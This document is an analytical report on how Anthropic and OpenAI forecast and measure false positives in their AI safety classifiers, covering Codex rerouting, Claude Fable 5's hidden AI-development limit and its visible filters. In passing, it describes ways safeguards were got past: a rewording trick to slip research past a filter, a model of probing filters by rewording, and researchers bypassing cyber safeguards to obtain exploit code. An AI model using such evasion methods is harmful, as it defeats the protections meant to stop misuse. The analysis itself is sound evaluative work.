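- The 2025 figure is a rise in refusals over 5,000 conversations, and the 2026 figure is a share of individual queries.
- The 2025 classifiers covered only chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's API Safety Filters*, a help page, describes filters for biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as well.
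- The 2025 sample came from free and Pro accounts on Claude.ai, while the 2026 paper refers only to production traffic on Sonnet 4.5.

The difference in units alone could account for the whole drop. If conversations average 7.6 queries and each flag falls in a different conversation, refusing 0.05% of queries affects 0.38% of conversations. Real flags cluster, so the true share is probably smaller. The wider subject matter should raise the rate, because a filter for four kinds of weapon should flag more than a filter for one.

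The comparison within the second paper is more reliable because it uses the same unit throughout. It shows a drop from 0.073% to 0.050%, or about 32%. That is a real reduction if the traffic was similar, but it is much smaller than 87%.

### Anthropic's claims between the papers

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 that September, both with classifiers of this type. CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, quoted Anthropic's claim in the Sonnet 4.5 announcement that the company had cut false positives by a factor of ten since first describing the classifiers, and by a factor of two since releasing Opus 4. When a classifier interrupted a conversation, the user could continue it with the older Sonnet 4, an early form of the fallback that Anthropic later used for Fable 5.

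A reduction by a factor of ten means little without the rate it started from. Three candidates appear in the first paper:

| Starting rate | Implied rate for Sonnet 4.5 | Implied rate for Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 44% (prototype) | 4.4% | 8.8% |
| 1.74% (revised, four kinds of weapon) | 0.17% | 0.35% |
| 0.38 points (revised, chemical weapons) | 0.038% | 0.076% |

The last row closely matches the second paper, in which Cunningham and colleagues report 0.038% for the exchange classifier and 0.073% for the last generation. Anthropic may therefore have used the last generation on Opus 4 and the exchange classifier on Sonnet 4.5 at launch, and divided the new rate by the first paper's 0.38 percentage points. Both of Anthropic's factors would then be arithmetically correct.

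This is a reconstruction from three rounded numbers, and neither CyberScoop's quotations from the announcement nor the second paper confirms it. If it is right, the factor of ten has the same problem as the 87%, because it compares conversations with queries and a filter for one kind of weapon with a filter for four kinds. The factor of two would be sounder, since both rates would come from the same kind of count.

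It would also mean that refusals on Sonnet 4.5 went up after launch, from 38 per 100,000 queries with the exchange classifier to 50 with the production version. The same update could be described as 87% fewer refusals than the original or a third more than last autumn.

Anthropic has continued to report improvements in relative terms. In August 2026, it announced that a change to Fable 5's much wider filters had reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its testing.

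### What outsiders could repeat

Outsiders can read the first paper's rules for chemical weapons and the prompt that selected chemistry conversations, and they can download WildChat, MMLU and GPQA. They could also use the published training method to build a similar classifier, but not an identical one, because Sharma and colleagues withheld some details for security reasons.

Outsiders could also test a released model directly by sending it harmless exam questions and counting the blocks. Blocks are fairly easy to tell from the model's own refusals because users receive an error message when the filters detect something, as another Anthropic help page, *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's Safety Filters*, explains. At a false positive rate near 26%, a test of 200 graduate-level chemistry questions would have a standard error of about 3 percentage points, which is easily small enough to show whether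 the filters still block harmless advanced chemistry questions as often as they did in 2025.

Outsiders cannot verify the figures for ordinary traffic because they do not have the 5,000 conversations or the month of queries to Sonnet 4.5. They also cannot check how many of the flagged queries were harmless or how many people sent them.

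## OpenAI's rerouting of Codex users, February 2026

On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a language model for Codex, its programming tool that edits files and runs commands for developers. The model did so well in hacking tests that OpenAI could not rule out that it would make serious attacks easier. The company therefore began sending traffic that looked like risky security work to a less capable model, GPT-5.2. Anthropic later used the same kind of fallback for Fable 5. In *Cyber Safety*, a page for developers, OpenAI wrote that it expected the measure to affect "a very small portion of traffic", but it gave no number.

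This wording is hard to contradict, since OpenAI could have called either 0.1% or 3% of requests very small. The page also does not define affected traffic or explain how OpenAI made the estimate. The definition matters because OpenAI's checks at launch could restrict a whole account, including its unflagged requests.

### How flags led to restrictions

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, describes a two-stage monitor. A fast classifier picks out content related to cybersecurity, and a slower model then sorts it by risk. "Low risk dual use" covers legitimate security work that an attacker might also find useful. "High risk dual use" includes complex exploits and large-scale scanning, and "harmful actions" include working malware and stolen passwords. The monitor flags content in the last two categories.

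OpenAI used the flags to reroute some traffic and track strikes against each account. After automated analysis, and human review in some high-risk cases, it could warn the user, restrict the account's access to advanced cyber abilities, or suspend the account. Users who often did high-risk dual-use work had to verify their identity to keep full access.

They did this through a trusted access programme, which OpenAI announced the same day in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026). Individuals could verify themselves online, and companies could apply for a whole team. OpenAI warned that the checks might affect developers and security professionals while it was still adjusting its classifiers.

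People whose accounts OpenAI had restricted by mistake could report the error, but they had to pass the same identity check to regain access to GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI recognized that this would not suit everyone. It planned to move "in most cases" from account-level checks to request-level checks, which reroute only the request that looks risky.

### The monitor's errors in testing

The system card reports the second stage's precision, the share of its flags that were correct, as 37.1% for users' prompts and 24.1% for the model's responses. These figures don't measure precision in ordinary use, because OpenAI built the test from attacks that an earlier monitor had missed and from borderline cases between low and high risk.

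The card also does not give a false positive rate for the test itself, or the ratio of acceptable to risky prompts needed to calculate one. For every 100 risky prompts in the test, the monitor caught about 78 (77.8%) and wrongly flagged about 132 acceptable ones. The false positive rate would be 44% if the test had 300 acceptable prompts for every 100 risky ones, and 13% if it had 1,000.

OpenAI chose to accept many false positives. According to a note beneath the results, it prioritized catching dangerous activity over avoiding mistakes, and the safeguards would sometimes block low-risk use. Many correct flags would also affect legitimate users, because penetration testers, whom companies pay to break into their own systems, routinely do high-risk dual-use work. OpenAI said it started Trusted Access on the first day because it expected the monitor to flag some valuable uses of this kind.

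The card describes far more work on missed attacks than on harmless requests that the monitor wrongly flagged. Testers spent 3,526 hours looking for ways past the second stage and for harmful content it failed to block, but the card has only the precision figures for wrongly flagged requests. OpenAI had tested the first stage on a sample representing production traffic. Running both stages on such a sample would have given a flag rate, and grouping the requests by account would have given a rough forecast of how many accounts would collect several strikes.

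### Why account-level checks affect more work

Suppose 1,000 developers each send 1,000 requests a week. Ten of them do security work, and the monitor flags 20 requests from each of the ten. That makes 200 flags in a million requests, or 0.02% of traffic. If OpenAI reroutes only the flagged requests, each of these ten developers has 2% of their requests sent to the weaker model.

Now suppose that OpenAI restricts an account after its third flag. If the flags are evenly spaced, each of the ten developers reaches the third flag after 150 requests, and the other 850, or 85% of the week's requests, go to the weaker model. From the next week on, all of their requests go to it unless OpenAI lifts the restriction. Rerouted traffic rises from 0.02% to 0.85% of the total, which OpenAI could still describe as a very small portion.

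Strikes can also build up on the accounts of people who do nothing unusual. In the next example, all requests are harmless and the monitor flags 0.05% of them at random. The third flag again restricts the account, strikes never expire, and no user verifies their identity. These rules are hypothetical because OpenAI has not published its thresholds.

| | Week 1 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Requests the monitor would flag | 0.05% | 0.05% |
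| Accounts restricted by the end of the week | 1.4% | 32% |
| Requests sent to the weaker model | 0.4% | 26% |

Under these rules, a forecast based on the first week would be much too low for the fourth, even though the classifier and the traffic stayed the same. Expiring strikes or a careful human review would slow the growth in affected users. A threshold also protects people with a single mistaken flag. If each request were checked separately, 39% of these users would have at least one request rerouted in the first week, but almost all of them would have only one or two rerouted.

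Heavy users reach any fixed number of strikes sooner. The Codex monitor reads tool calls and outputs as well as prompts, so a long programming task gives it many chances to flag legitimate work by mistake.

### What users noticed

Around 10 to 12 February, Codex users began to report that a different model was answering them. In *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026), a post on the discussion site Hacker News, a subscriber to OpenAI's Pro plan wrote that Codex had worked normally from the morning, then suddenly became much slower and felt different. The user turned on Codex's logs, and an entry from the evening of 12 February showed that GPT-5.2 had produced a completed response. The user added that the problem had come back even though they had verified their identity with OpenAI.

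At first, many users could have learned of the rerouting only from such logs. According to OpenAI, an early test version of the Codex command-line program displayed a notice when OpenAI rerouted a request, and other versions would follow within days. A participant in *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, quoted an unsigned message that reads like a statement from OpenAI staff. The message promised notices in all Codex products, with a link to Trusted Access. The participant also accused OpenAI of locking people out with false alarms about cybersecurity.

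Some users also attributed the wrongful flags to a bug that OpenAI had already fixed. If they were right, the episode is weak evidence of how accurate the monitor was when it worked as intended. It would still be evidence against the forecast, because an account restriction harms a developer just as much when a bug causes it as when a classifier's misjudgement does.

OpenAI's launch post, system card and *Cyber Safety* page do not give the share of users wrongly rerouted during those days, and no first-hand figure was found elsewhere. The complaints show that people were rerouted and that some believed it was a mistake, but not how often this happened, because users who had no trouble had no reason to post and many rerouted users may never have noticed.

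### What the logs can show

The model name in a log is much better evidence of which model produced an answer than a user's impression. Another participant in the *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex* thread found GPT-5.3-Codex about three times slower than its predecessor and suspected heavy demand on launch day, so a slow answer could come from either model.

With such entries, a user can count how many of their requests went to GPT-5.2. If a randomly chosen group of users did this, outsiders could estimate both the share of requests rerouted and the share of people affected. If 1,000 such users found no rerouted requests, the 3/n rule would put the share of users affected below about 0.3%. Outsiders could not make such estimates from the logs of people who already suspected a problem.

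Even a representative set of logs would give only the rate of rerouting, not the false positive rate. The log entry in the Hacker News post does not include the reason for the switch, so a reader cannot tell whether a safety flag or some other fault caused it. The method also depends on OpenAI recording the name of the model that actually answered.

### The forecast for later models

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026 with tighter limits on sensitive security requests and new protections against repeated misuse, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is out with expanded cybersecurity safeguards* (2026). In *GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access for Cyber*, OpenAI promised approved defenders fewer refusals by its classifiers for tasks such as analysing malware and checking patches. OpenAI was more direct about the effect on everyone else in *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window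 narrows*, which said that GPT-5.6's safeguards "can also block legitimate defensive work".

The forecast has hardly changed. In *Cybersecurity checks*, a page for companies that build on its models, OpenAI expects "only a small portion of traffic" to be affected, and still gives no number. The page covers GPT-5.6 Cyber and GPT-6 Cyber. The earlier forecast included the word "very", but its omission here does not show that the rate went up, because the page is about OpenAI's programming interface (API), where the safeguards differ from those in Codex.

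OpenAI's *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, a report on an earlier model's faults, estimated that a bug that could make answers switch language mid-sentence had affected less than 0.25% of sessions. Counting rerouted sessions should be easier, since OpenAI's own system decides when to reroute.

The move to request-level checks looks incomplete, at least in the API. OpenAI may still temporarily withdraw access to the model if suspicious activity passes a threshold. The wording of this policy is almost identical to a passage that the forum participant quoted for GPT-5.3-Codex. The restriction can cover an entire organization unless the organization labels its traffic with a separate identifier for each user. If a software company with 10,000 customers doesn't use these identifiers, flags on one customer's requests could interrupt the service for all 10,000. For organizations whose data it does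 not retain, OpenAI adds request-level blocks to these wider restrictions.

Trusted Access, now called Daybreak, has more requirements than it did in February. Individuals need a paid plan, a physical security key and stricter login settings as well as an identity check, and OpenAI may still turn them down. Approval also no longer helps with every model. On GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship, only the higher tier, Daybreak Red, reduces refusals, and individuals generally cannot apply for it. An independent security researcher with the lower tier, Daybreak Blue, therefore gets the same safeguards on Astra as other users.

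Users have continued to report mistakes. In *My Pro 5x Account Received a False "Cyber Abuse" Warning Email*, another post on OpenAI's forum, a user denied any such abuse and complained that the email did not identify the activity behind the warning. OpenAI warns on a support page that its system may still block, slow or reroute approved users' requests, and asks them to report clearly defensive work that it blocks. On the same page, OpenAI apologizes for a fault in the verification process that led it to remove some people's Daybreak Blue access. They had to apply again, with no guarantee of approval. The page does not include the number of people affected.

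## Claude Fable 5's hidden limit on AI development work

In June 2026 Anthropic made Claude Fable 5 less useful for developing frontier language models, meaning the most capable ones. Users could not see when this limit applied to them. Anthropic described it in the 319-page system card released with the model on 9 June. Unlike OpenAI, which published no number for its rerouting of Codex users, Anthropic published a forecast of the limit's effect. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a post in Zvi Mowshowitz's AI newsletter, quotes the forecast as "~0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations". Anthropic dropped the hidden version within about two days.

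### What the limit did

Anthropic's examples of the targeted work were pretraining pipelines (the systems that feed text to a model in the first and largest stage of its training), infrastructure for training across many machines, and machine learning chip design. Fable 5's other filters triggered a visible fallback to Opus 4.8. When the new safeguards detected frontier AI development, Fable 5 would still answer, but less well, and the user would see no sign of the change.

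Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, by the open-model researcher Nathan Lambert, quotes Anthropic's examples of methods. Prompt modification changes the user's request before it reaches the model. A steering vector is a list of numbers that the developer adds to the model's internal calculations to push its answers in a chosen direction. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains only a small part of the model or a small addition to it. Anthropic did not say which of these it used or how much worse the answers became.

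Anthropic was concerned that Fable 5 would speed up other developers, whose models might be as dangerous as its own but have weaker safeguards. It said it was unsure how severe this risk was. Its terms of service already forbid customers from using Claude to build competing models, but that does little to stop people willing to break the rules. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic later clarified that the limit was aimed mainly at foreign adversaries.

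Anthropic gave its reason for hiding the limit only after the protests, in posts on X quoted by Willison (2026) in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*. It said that a visible safeguard has to be robust because people can probe it, while a hidden one can be targeted more narrowly.

Suppose someone probes a filter by rewording a forbidden request, and each rewording has a 10% chance of getting through. Over 20 independent attempts, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.9^20, or 88%. If the filter is visible, the sender knows which wording worked and can use it again. To reduce the chance over 20 attempts to 10%, the developer would need a filter strict enough that each attempt succeeds only about 0.5% of the time, which would also flag more harmless requests. If the filter is hidden, the sender has 20 answers that look normal and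 must work out which are good.

### What the two numbers leave open

This forecast is more informative than most because it includes a figure for organizations. If the limit had affected 0.03% of requests at random, an organization that sent 10,000 requests would have had a 95% chance of having at least one affected. For the limit to affect fewer than 0.1% of organizations, either nearly all organizations must send only a handful of requests, or the affected requests must be heavily concentrated in a small share of organizations.

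How badly the limit affected those few organizations depends on how much traffic they sent. If they sent a share s of all traffic, and all of the affected 0.03% came from them, the limit affected 0.03% / s of their traffic.

| Affected organizations' share of all traffic | Share of their own traffic affected |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 30% |
| 1% | 3% |
| 10% | 0.3% |

If the affected organizations made up 0.1% of all customers, those in the first row would be of average size and would get weakened answers in almost a third of their work. Those in the last row would be a hundred times larger than average and would rarely encounter the limit. Anthropic did not publish the size of the affected organizations, so the forecast is consistent with either case.

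It also did not define an organization. A single account might belong to a small laboratory, a university or a software company that passes on requests from thousands of customers. Suppose Anthropic had 100,000 customer organizations and the limit affected 90 of them. At most 900 people would be affected if each of the 90 had 10 Fable 5 users, and at most 450,000 if each had 5,000.

"Traffic" is just as ambiguous, since it could mean requests, sessions or the amount of text. Work on training code often involves long files and many steps. If the affected requests were ten times as long as the average, 0.03% of requests would contain about 0.3% of the text.

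The estimate is a flag rate, so it counts covert competitors and legitimate researchers together. Anthropic later claimed that the hidden safeguards had allowed it to launch with "very few false positives", but gave no number. With a flag rate this low, the false positive rate must also have been low, but legitimate work could have accounted for any share of the flags, from none to all.

That share also depends on whom Anthropic regards as legitimate. A student who trains a small language model uses some of the same code as a company that trains a large one, and applying the limit to the student would clearly be a mistake. Lambert builds models for others to study and modify, and considers this work important for safety. If Anthropic regards such models as competitors to Claude, it would count applying the limit to him as correct.

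Anthropic also does not explain in the quoted passage how it arrived at 0.03%. Fable 5 had no general users before 9 June, so any traffic used for the estimate probably came from older models or from customers with early access. Measuring a rate that low with a relative standard error of 10% would take about 330,000 requests. Anthropic has enough traffic to replay that many, but a rough guess could have produced the same rounded figure.

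### Testing a limit that leaves no trace

If the hits had been visible, outsiders could easily have checked the first number. By the 3/n rule, finding no hits in 10,000 randomly chosen requests would have put the rate below about 0.03%. A sample of that size could also have shown that the forecast was too low. If the true rate were 0.03% and the hits were independent, such a sample would contain three hits on average, and only about one in a thousand such samples would contain ten or more.

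But users could not tell when the limit had weakened an answer, because the answer still came from Fable 5. Codex users could at least find the name GPT-5.2 in their logs. Anthropic's figure for the visible filters would not have helped either, because a session in which only the hidden limit acted would have counted as one without a fallback. Anthropic's launch announcement, quoted by Interconnects, described Fable 5's performance in sessions without a fallback as "effectively the same as that of Mythos 5", the version for vetted partners.

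Outsiders could still have compared the quality of answers. Suppose Fable 5 normally solves 80% of a set of programming tasks and solves 60% under the limit. (Both rates are invented.) For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, a tester needs about

7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

tasks in each group, where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. This comes to about 80 tasks with the limit and 80 without it, which an AI company could easily afford.

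The same method cannot practically measure how often the limit affects ordinary traffic. If the limit affects 0.03% of tasks, the average success rate falls from 80% to 79.994%, and by the formula each group would need about 700 million tasks. The tester would also need a copy of the model without the limit, which the general public did not have.

A well-funded competitor could therefore discover more easily than an ordinary user that the limit applied to its work. It could compare Fable 5's results on its own training code with the model's results on other code of similar difficulty, or with another model's results. A student with one disappointing answer could not tell whether the limit, the wording of the question or an ordinary mistake had caused it. Hiding the limit would still have slowed the competitor down, because it would have needed dozens of tasks to learn whether a new wording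 avoided the limit, compared with one task if the filter were visible.

### The protest and the reversal

Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the statement, on page 13 of the system card, caused an immediate outcry. In an earlier post, Willison (2026) wrote that he believed Anthropic had never announced such silent interventions before.

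Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that the critics included people who usually side with Anthropic on safety. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, wrote that the "secret sabotage" strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety as an excuse for monopoly. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, feared that the limit would hold back medical researchers when they reached the AI part of their work.

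Some critics disputed the forecast. Mowshowitz saw many confident claims on Twitter that the real rate must have been far above 0.03%, but the people making them could not have counted hits any better than other users could. Lambert accepted that the limit would affect only a small percentage of users, but objected because he was likely to be one of them. He wrote that he could not trust the best model in the world in his own field. He also asked why Anthropic had not used a visible classifier, as it had for other subjects.

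Within about two days, Anthropic did what Lambert had suggested. In a statement sent to Claburn (2026, *It blocked us at 'hello!' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*) on the evening of 10 June, the company said that flagged requests would now visibly fall back to Opus 4.8 and that companies using the model through its API would receive a reason for each refusal. Anthropic apologized for having made "the wrong tradeoff".

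An Anthropic spokesperson also admitted to Goldman that, with the change, users "may experience more false positives" while the company refined the classifiers. In its posts on X, Anthropic said that visible safeguards are easier to work around, so keeping them robust means flagging more harmless requests. This was a new forecast about legitimate users, but Anthropic did not estimate how large the increase would be.

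Lambert praised the quick change but said it did not fully repair the broken trust. Willison would have preferred Anthropic to drop restrictions on AI development altogether.

### Visibility against precision

Mowshowitz understood why Anthropic had hidden the limit but thought it had misjudged the harm. Once users know that a model may secretly give them worse answers, anyone who gets an odd answer about machine learning can suspect sabotage. He imagined a case in which that suspicion affects 3% of queries and 10% or even 50% of organizations. He argued that this would be far worse than visibly moving users to a weaker model in 0.3% of cases, which is ten times the share that Anthropic estimated the limit would affect. Anthropic's forecast covers only the queries that the limit affects, while in his example users worry about 100 times as many.

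He made up those percentages to illustrate the point, and nobody appears to have measured how many users became suspicious. The protests show that some researchers distrusted the model, but the people who posted angrily aren't a representative sample of Fable 5's users, just as the people who complained about Codex weren't representative of OpenAI's users.

There are serious arguments for hiding the limit. Mowshowitz considered the hidden version the most user-friendly option compatible with Anthropic's aims, judged only by the answers people receive. A narrow hidden limit gives the full model to many people whom a broader visible filter would interrupt. He also pointed out that all AI companies already inhibit some answers through training, which users cannot see. People can also learn from a visible filter how to avoid it. Mowshowitz quoted one user who claimed to get interpretability research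 (the study of how models work internally) past Fable 5 by repeating "for safety reasons" and never using the word "improve". He suspected that such posts were mostly jokes, but someone could seriously use the same method to evade a filter.

Anthropic has not given the size of the increase in false positives, so the two versions cannot be compared on numbers alone. If a visible filter flagged 0.3% of requests and nearly all the extra flags fell on harmless work, about 27 more harmless requests in every 10,000 would go to Opus 4.8. Most users would probably prefer that to wondering whether each answer had been limited, but the preference would be less obvious if the filter flagged 3% of requests.

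Users also cannot report mistakes made by a hidden limit, so Anthropic would have had to find every false positive itself. With the visible version, it asked people to report mistaken flags through a feedback command, a thumbs-down button or an appeal form, and said it would use the reports to adjust the classifiers. These reports could make a visible filter more precise over time, even if it starts out less precise than a hidden one.

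### The revised system card

Anthropic replaced the system card on 11 June. The table compares the original section on new safeguards with the revised one in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026).

| | 9 June | 11 June |
|---|---|---|
| Response to flagged AI development work | Fable 5 answers less effectively, without notice | In the apps, an Opus model answers and the user is told. In the API, the request is blocked by default, with a reason |
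| Work expected to be unaffected | The vast majority of coding work | The vast majority of AI development or research |
| Estimated share of traffic | About 0.03% | None given |
| Estimated share of organizations | Fewer than 0.1% | None given |
| Precision | Anthropic will continue to improve it | Anthropic put robustness and coverage first to launch sooner, and will work on precision |

Anthropic was right to remove the two estimates, because they described a measure it was replacing. But it published no new estimate, even though it expected more false positives. The section still had none after another revision on 25 June. The list of changes includes the new fallback, and even the deletion of the word "further" elsewhere in the card, but not the removal of the estimates.

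The remaining assurance about "the vast majority" of AI development is much weaker than the old figure. If AI development makes up 2% of traffic and "the vast majority" means 90% of it, the classifier could flag 0.2% of all traffic, almost seven times the original estimate, without contradicting Anthropic.

The new version is at least easier to check. The API returns a category with each refusal, so if AI development has its own category, a company can count how often the filter blocks such requests. As with the Codex logs, a random sample of companies could pool their counts to estimate the filter's reach, but there is no current forecast to compare that estimate with.

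The old forecast was still circulating on 27 November 2026, when EconoTimes' *Anthropic Restricts Claude Fable 5 on Frontier AI Development Tasks* reported the hidden controls, the 0.03% and the 0.1% as current.

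## Claude Fable 5's visible filters, June to September 2026

Fable 5's visible filters cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means copying a model by training another one on its answers. Anthropic wrote in its launch announcement of 9 June that these filters trigger, on average, in less than 5% of sessions. Their reach was far wider than that of its hidden limit on AI development work, which it expected to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Anthropic changed the visible filters three times over the next three months and published a percentage reduction in flags for two of the changes. The July change flagged more harmless requests, but Anthropic did not publish how many more.

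### Where the 5% came from

Anthropic described the evidence behind the forecast only as "early data", which showed that more than 95% of Fable sessions involved no fallback. Anthropic did not say whose sessions these were, how many it had counted or over what period, and it did not estimate how many of the flags were harmless.

This estimate, like the one for the hidden limit, was made before the model was in general use, so the sessions probably came from Anthropic's staff or from customers with early access. Early testers named in the announcement include Stripe (payments), Cognition (coding) and IMC (trading). If most of the sessions came from companies like these, few would have involved biology, and the general public would trigger the biology filter more often than the early data suggested.

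An average can also hide differences between products. For example, if the chat product Claude.ai accounted for a fifth of all sessions and 15% of its sessions had a fallback, while the rate everywhere else was 2%, the average would be 4.6%. The forecast would be correct, but Claude.ai users would have fallbacks about three times as often as they expected.

A single flag can affect many answers. According to Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the conversation stays on Opus, the weaker model, after a fallback unless the user switches back. Switching back may trigger the filter again because the flagged message is still part of the conversation. If the second of 20 messages is flagged and the user doesn't switch back, Opus writes 19 of the 20 answers.

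Dianne Na Penn, Anthropic's head of product management, research and labs, told Fortune (2026) that the filters would initially block some benign requests.

### How reports misread the forecast

The Executive Brief's headline, *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits*, presented Anthropic's forecast as an error rate. The forecast covers all flagged sessions, including those flagged correctly. The word “hello” came from one user's bug report and is unrelated to the 5% figure.

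Anthropic had not immediately answered Claburn's request for a count of refusals, so he wrote, more cautiously, that the actual false positive rate might be above or below 5%. But if few sessions were harmful, a rate much above 5% would have meant that the forecast was wrong.

Developments Today's *A powerful model lands with an immediate usability problem*, based on a Fast Company article, gives a figure that makes the filters look a hundred times rarer. It says that, according to Anthropic, fallbacks affect about 0.05% of queries. No first-hand source for this number was found. It is not in the launch announcement or in Anthropic's 11 June statement about its changes to the safeguards.

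The number may have started as 5% written as the decimal 0.05, with a percent sign added later. It may instead come from Anthropic's research on Constitutional Classifiers, which reported a refusal rate of 0.05% for a different model with narrower filters. Both explanations are guesses.

One percentage is a share of queries and the other is a share of sessions, so they could in principle both be true. If each query independently had a 0.05% chance of being flagged, sessions would need about 103 queries each for 5% of them to contain a flag. A long programming session might have that many, but a short chat would not.

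### Harmless requests that users reported

The best-documented complaint came from Mike Famulare, a principal research scientist at the Gates Foundation's Institute for Disease Modeling. In a bug report quoted by Claburn, he wrote that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, switched to Opus 4.8 on the first message of essentially every session on his account. In one of those sessions, he had typed only "hello!".

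According to Hyrax (2026), a software company's blog, Famulare saw the same result in six consecutive sessions and concluded that the classifier was reacting to text that Claude Code sends with every message. This text includes the names of outside data sources the user has connected, and one of his was called "IHME_Global_Burden_of_Disease_Historic_Projections". Anthropic warns on its help page that the filters check everything the model reads, including files, search results and connected services, which supports his explanation in general terms.

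If Famulare was right, his flags were about as clustered as possible, because his setup caused them and would have triggered a fallback whatever he asked. A test set of harmless prompts would reveal this kind of mistake only if the developer also tested the prompts with the tools that real users connect.

Others reported that the filters flagged ordinary words and subjects. Derya Unutmaz, an immunologist at the Jackson Laboratory, complained that Fable 5 treated the word "cancer" as a biosecurity risk. *Anthropic Claude Fable 5 Safeguards Block Requests on Cybersecurity* (2026) describes a similar case, in which Claude switched to Opus 4.8 after a Business Insider reporter asked about types of cancer and how misinformation about cancer spreads online. According to the accompanying notice, the safeguards flag "most cybersecurity or biology topics" and may also catch safe content.

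Claburn lists further bug reports, including one about editing an application security architect's résumé and one about management software for a laboratory that does no research.

These reports show that the filters flagged harmless requests, but not how often. Claburn notes that Claude has an estimated 18 to 30 million users, so even a small percentage can produce many complaints. Famulare's report is still useful because it suggests a cause that Anthropic could check and fix.

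### How biologists could be blocked under a low average

At launch, Anthropic announced that most requests related to biology and chemistry would fall back "for the time being". In August, it wrote that it had intentionally launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. It had expected many false positives but preferred them to delaying the model for everyone by weeks or months.

This is compatible with a low average if few sessions involve biology. If a share b of sessions involves biology, and the filters trigger in a share r of those sessions and a share s of the others, then

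average rate = b × r + (1 − b) × s.

With b = 3%, r = 95% and s = 1%, the average is 3.8%. Someone who uses Fable 5 only for biology would have a fallback in 19 of every 20 sessions, and everyone else in 1 of every 100.

The formula also limits how common biology sessions could have been. If 95% of them had a fallback and the average across all sessions was below 5%, biology sessions made up less than 5.3% of the total. That may be realistic for a group of software and finance companies. It is harder to stay under that limit in a public chat product, where people ask about symptoms, lab results and biology homework, all of which the launch filters often flagged.

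Independent evaluators found very different fallback rates depending on the work they gave Fable 5. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, recorded fallbacks in about 8% of the tasks in its Intelligence Index, mostly on science questions. It recorded only 2% on GDPval-AA, a test of professional work tasks. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter The Batch, collects results from other evaluators.

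| Test | Type of work | Share blocked or rerouted |
|---|---|---|
| GDPval-AA | Professional work tasks | 2% |
| Intelligence Index | Ten tests combined | About 8% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Difficult academic questions | 9% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Long tasks with checkable results | About 35% |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | At least 38% |
| Vals AI's biology and cybersecurity questions | Questions in two filtered subjects | Nearly 100% |

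Fable 5 refused at least 37.6% of the questions in GPQA Diamond, a figure inferred from two scores from the evaluator Vals AI. The combined score was 93.18% when Opus 4.8 answered the questions that Fable 5 refused, and 55.56% when those refusals counted as failures. Each refusal can remove at most one correct answer, so the difference between the scores is the minimum share of questions refused. On Vals AI's overall index, counting refusals as failures lowered the score by only 0.22 percentage points.

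The Decoder contrasted Artificial Analysis's 8% with Anthropic's forecast of less than 5%. The comparison does not refute the forecast, because Artificial Analysis's index has a much higher proportion of difficult science questions than ordinary use, and it counts tasks instead of sessions.

*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, an unsigned report published online, describes a test of Fable 5 on 120 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, 15 in each of eight subjects, sent through Claude Code. The filters blocked all 15 questions on high-school biology, 11 on virology, 9 on college chemistry and 8 on college medicine. They blocked none of the 45 questions on mathematics, philosophy and econometrics, and none of the 15 on computer security. Opus 4.8 answered all 120, so the blocks came from Fable 5's filters.

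The report's overall rate of 36% depends on the choice of subjects, since half of them were in or close to biology and chemistry. The results for single subjects are more useful, although 15 questions is a small sample. All 15 biology questions were blocked, so the true rate for such questions is at least about 82% at 95% confidence. Zero blocks in 45 questions on unrelated subjects would be compatible with a true rate of about 6%, which is higher than Anthropic's average.

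The report also emphasizes that the filters blocked high-school biology more often than virology, 15 against 11. If the true rates were equal, a difference this large would arise by chance about one time in ten, so it is weak evidence that the filters were more likely to block school biology. The bigger problem is that they blocked school biology at all, including a question about natural selection in giraffes.

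The filter blocked none of the MMLU questions on computer security, whereas Vals AI reported a block rate of nearly 100% on cybersecurity. The MMLU questions test textbook knowledge, and the cybersecurity filter may react mainly to practical tasks such as working with vulnerable code, which would explain the difference.

### July: more flags on ordinary coding

The filters described in the launch forecast were in public use for only a few days. On 12 June the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new cybersecurity classifier.

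The government had acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way around the original safeguards. With their method, Fable 5 identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. The new classifier blocks the method in more than 99% of cases, but Anthropic warned that it would also flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic did not say how much more often.

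Anthropic did not consider the blocked behaviour especially dangerous. Every model it tested, including its small model Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. By Anthropic's account, then, coders faced more mistaken flags because Anthropic was blocking something they could already do with other models.

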